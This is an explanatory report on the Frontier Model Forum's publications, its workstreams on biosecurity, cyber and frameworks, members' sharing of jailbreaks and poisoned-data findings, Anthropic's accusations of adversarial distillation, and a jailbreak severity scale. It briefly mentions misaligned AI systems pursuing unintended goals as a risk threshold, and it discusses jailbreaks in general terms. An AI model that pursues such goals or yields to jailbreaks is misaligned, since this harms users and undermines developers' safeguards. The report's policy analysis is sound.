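The Forum lists 24 papers published between October 2023 and July 2026: 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update. Its members also exchange confidential warnings under an agreement they signed in 2025. The Forum usually publishes under its own name, so it is hard to tell what each company contributed. Anthropic's influence is easiest to see in the Forum's description of a threshold for biological risk, which drew on Anthropic's safety policy, and in the Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks, which was released about four months after Anthropic published a very similar draft.

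The first paper, *What is Red Teaming?*, came out on 24 October 2023, the day before the founders announced Meserole's appointment. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The Forum had almost no staff at the time, so people at the four companies presumably wrote most of the paper. The next paper, on measuring the computing power used to train a model, came out six months later. The Forum then published more regularly, with seven papers in 2024, eight in 2025 and eight in the first seven months of 2026.

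### How AI-Bio turns company practice into a public paper

The AI-Bio workstream deals with the risk that AI models could help someone create a biological weapon. Biosafety experts from inside and outside the member firms meet "bi-monthly" (probably every two months), according to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report. They compare how companies imagine an attack, test their models and choose safeguards. These meetings contributed to three issue briefs in less than five months.

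In December 2024 the Forum published a classification of biological safety tests by method and subject area, which gave companies a common vocabulary for their tests. In March 2025 it proposed three tiers for reporting the results: some information should go to the public, some only to trusted experts, and some should stay private because it could help an attacker. The third brief, in May 2025, discussed how capable a model must be before its developer should become concerned.

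The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the published safety frameworks of all six member firms. It finds slight variations on one threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The developer should then assess the model further or add safeguards. Reaching the threshold does not by itself mean that an attack is feasible, since an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

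The Forum reproduced each company's wording in an appendix. Anthropic's version at the time, called CBRN-3, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It assumed attackers with a basic science background, funding and up to a year to work, but no specialist expertise. Anthropic would compare what these attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources available in 2023.

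The companies disagreed about that comparison. OpenAI used the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while Amazon and Meta used whatever is publicly available now. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a test task with 2023 resources, 30% with today's free tools, and 35% with a new model. The model adds 25 percentage points over the 2023 baseline but only five over today's. Anthropic might therefore add safeguards to a model that Amazon would consider a minor change. A fixed baseline year stops the standard from slipping as public tools improve, but the Forum warned that it may become too rigid over time. A month later, the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still treated the choice of baseline as an open question.

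The companies also had no shared definition of "significant", so although they agreed on what to measure, each is free to decide when its own model has crossed the threshold. The threshold they all shared covered only low-skilled attackers. Anthropic had a separate, higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that would substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

### The other workstreams

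The AI Security workstream covers protecting the models themselves. Its first brief, in July 2024, described how member firms secured frontier AI at the time. The AI-Cyber workstream covers how models are used in cyberattacks and defence. In November 2024 it published a starting point for security professionals who want to use frontier models defensively. Because such papers could also help attackers, experts review all of the workstream's material before publication, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page.

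AI-Nuclear is newer. It is not among the four workstreams in the annual report, but the menu on the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page included it by early 2026. Its only listed result is a January 2026 research update on nuclear security.

The Frontier AI Frameworks workstream has produced the longest series. After several briefs in 2024 and early 2025, the Forum published four technical reports between April and August 2025 on testing for dangerous capabilities, choosing risks and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessments. A fifth report, on advanced cyber risks, followed in February 2026.

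These reports could save a new developer a great deal of work, but they are less useful for checking what an existing developer does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives what the Forum calls a "field-wide perspective" and states that it does not describe any single organisation's methods. A reader can therefore learn from it that a practice exists, but not whether Anthropic follows it, and the Forum cannot make its members follow it.

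### How the Forum's guidance compares with Anthropic's own policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after it helped found the Forum. The policy explains how Anthropic manages potentially catastrophic risks from its models. The current version dates from February 2026, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub.

The Forum published its fifth technical report in the same month. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the core of a frontier AI framework: a developer identifies key risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether its models have reached them and adds safeguards if they have. Frameworks also include rules for governing this process.

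Anthropic's policy has the same basic design. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic promises to strengthen security and tighten controls on a model's release and use if the model reaches a threshold. Anthropic also tests its models at set intervals for warning signs.

The clearest difference is in the risks covered. Anthropic's thresholds under the policy now cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research in fields such as AI development, and misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. They do not cover hacking, which Anthropic addresses in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025. Anthropic uses that framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and other regulations. The Forum says every member has a framework that names advanced cyber threats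 as a key risk, which is true of Anthropic, but apparently because of this second document.

The similarities do not show who influenced whom. Anthropic published its policy 14 months before the Forum's first brief on the components of such frameworks, and it describes the policy as a model for industry-wide standards, so it may plausibly have shaped the Forum's account. However, the Forum bases its papers largely on what members already do, so the papers would resemble Anthropic's policy even if Anthropic's experts had said little in the meetings. The Forum also ties the core components to the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, which gave all of them a common source. Anthropic has revised its policy since then and could have taken ideas from the Forum when it did.

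### What the companies tell one another

In March 2025 the member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, or flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who may be responsible;
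- capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

For example, if Anthropic found a jailbreak that might also work on OpenAI's models, it could warn OpenAI before an attacker found it too. Without an agreement, Anthropic's lawyers would have to consider each time what the company could safely tell a competitor.

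In February 2026 the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared information covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this had helped firms make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

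The Forum did not report how many warnings its members had exchanged, which companies had sent them or what anyone had fixed as a result. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because describing an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. A count of warnings would carry much less risk, and without one, outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own claim that the system works.

The agreement also does not require companies to tell a regulator anything. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which the Forum published in May 2026, distinguishes the Forum's information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company typically notifies an authority within a set period after something goes wrong. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

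### The dispute over copied models

The best-documented use of the Forum's information sharing concerns adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of models, which Meserole raised in his testimony. Developers also commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

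| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents, and use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that avoid censored content |

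MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%. Anthropic said it traced the accounts through internet addresses, account data and technical infrastructure. It also said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

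The Forum published its own brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), on the same day. The brief names none of the three companies and makes its case entirely on safety and security grounds, with the same warning about missing safeguards that Meserole later gave Congress. The matching dates suggest that Anthropic and the Forum coordinated, though neither said so. The Forum also acknowledged that people use the same techniques for harmless purposes, which makes misuse hard to detect.

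Six weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Their account fits Anthropic's February statement that it was giving technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities.

The companies appear not to have gone beyond detecting distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole as saying that, because of antitrust law, members had been cautious about even discussing ways to spot distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He also testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months.

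US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Sharing the signs of a fraudulent account is probably lawful, but agreeing to limit who can use a new model could look like a deal to restrict supply. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and companies that ask the antitrust agencies for an opinion often wait months. On 23 July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect cooperation on certain AI security risks, including distillation by China and three other countries. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The people who wrote the article support the bill and helped develop the idea, so they have an interest in presenting the legal obstacle as serious.

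Others see more danger in loosening the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' views on whether AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that reduce competition. In October the Trump administration dismissed a request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The experts' views and the request both concerned a coordinated slowdown, which is a much bigger step than exchanging information about fraudulent accounts.

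Anthropic still faces legal risk. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Even if the suit fails, it gives their lawyers a reason to be careful about what the companies discuss at the Forum.

### Public safety or commercial interest?

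Action against distillation serves both, and the safety argument is strongest when the copier publishes its model for anyone to download. The original developer can block dangerous requests to its own model, but nobody can block requests to a copy running on a stranger's computer. Users can also easily remove whatever safety training the copy has. The abilities that Anthropic says the Chinese companies targeted, particularly coding, are also useful for cyberattacks.

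The commercial interest is just as plain. Anthropic complained that competitors can acquire its models' abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, and coding is among the most valuable things it sells. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that one research use of distillation is largely accepted, provided the researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor. That condition protects the developer's business and has little to do with whether the resulting model is safe.

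The Forum's brief is weakest on this point. It calls people who distil without permission "malicious actors", although a company may simply want a cheaper product. It also contains little about whether safeguards survive *authorised* distillation, although the new model could lose them that way too. If safety were the only concern, the developer's permission would matter less than what the new model can do and who can use it.

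Sharing technical signs of fraud is still a reasonable use of the Forum, since it gives the public some protection with little burden on honest customers. Joint decisions about whom to serve or when to release a model would need much closer scrutiny, because the members would profit from them even if the safety benefit were small.

### Rating jailbreaks

The Forum's largest project in late 2026 is a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little practical use, while others could give an attacker dangerous hacking abilities. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that organisations without a common method may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend time on minor problems before urgent ones. Ferreira likened the framework to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary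 software flaws.

The announcement of version 1.0 is undated, but the framework was public by 10 November 2026, when Ferreira's article appeared, and was probably released shortly before then. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December. It also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do not, the scale would not solve the problem of inconsistency.

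Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in the summer. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the draft on 3 July. Anthropic said it was developing the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to a powerful model for defensive security work. The four categories correspond closely:

| Question | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0 |
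|---|---|---|
| How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker can already do? | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How wide a range of tasks does it help with? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily can someone put it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can someone find it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

This match is stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than the resemblance between its safety policy and the Forum's reports, because it is specific and Anthropic's draft came first. But the Forum does not credit Anthropic with the idea, and other members may already have been working on it with Anthropic when the draft appeared. Amazon and Google both said in their launch statements that they had contributed. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public affairs, said only that the company was pleased to support the work,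 and thanked the Forum's team and security experts across the member companies.
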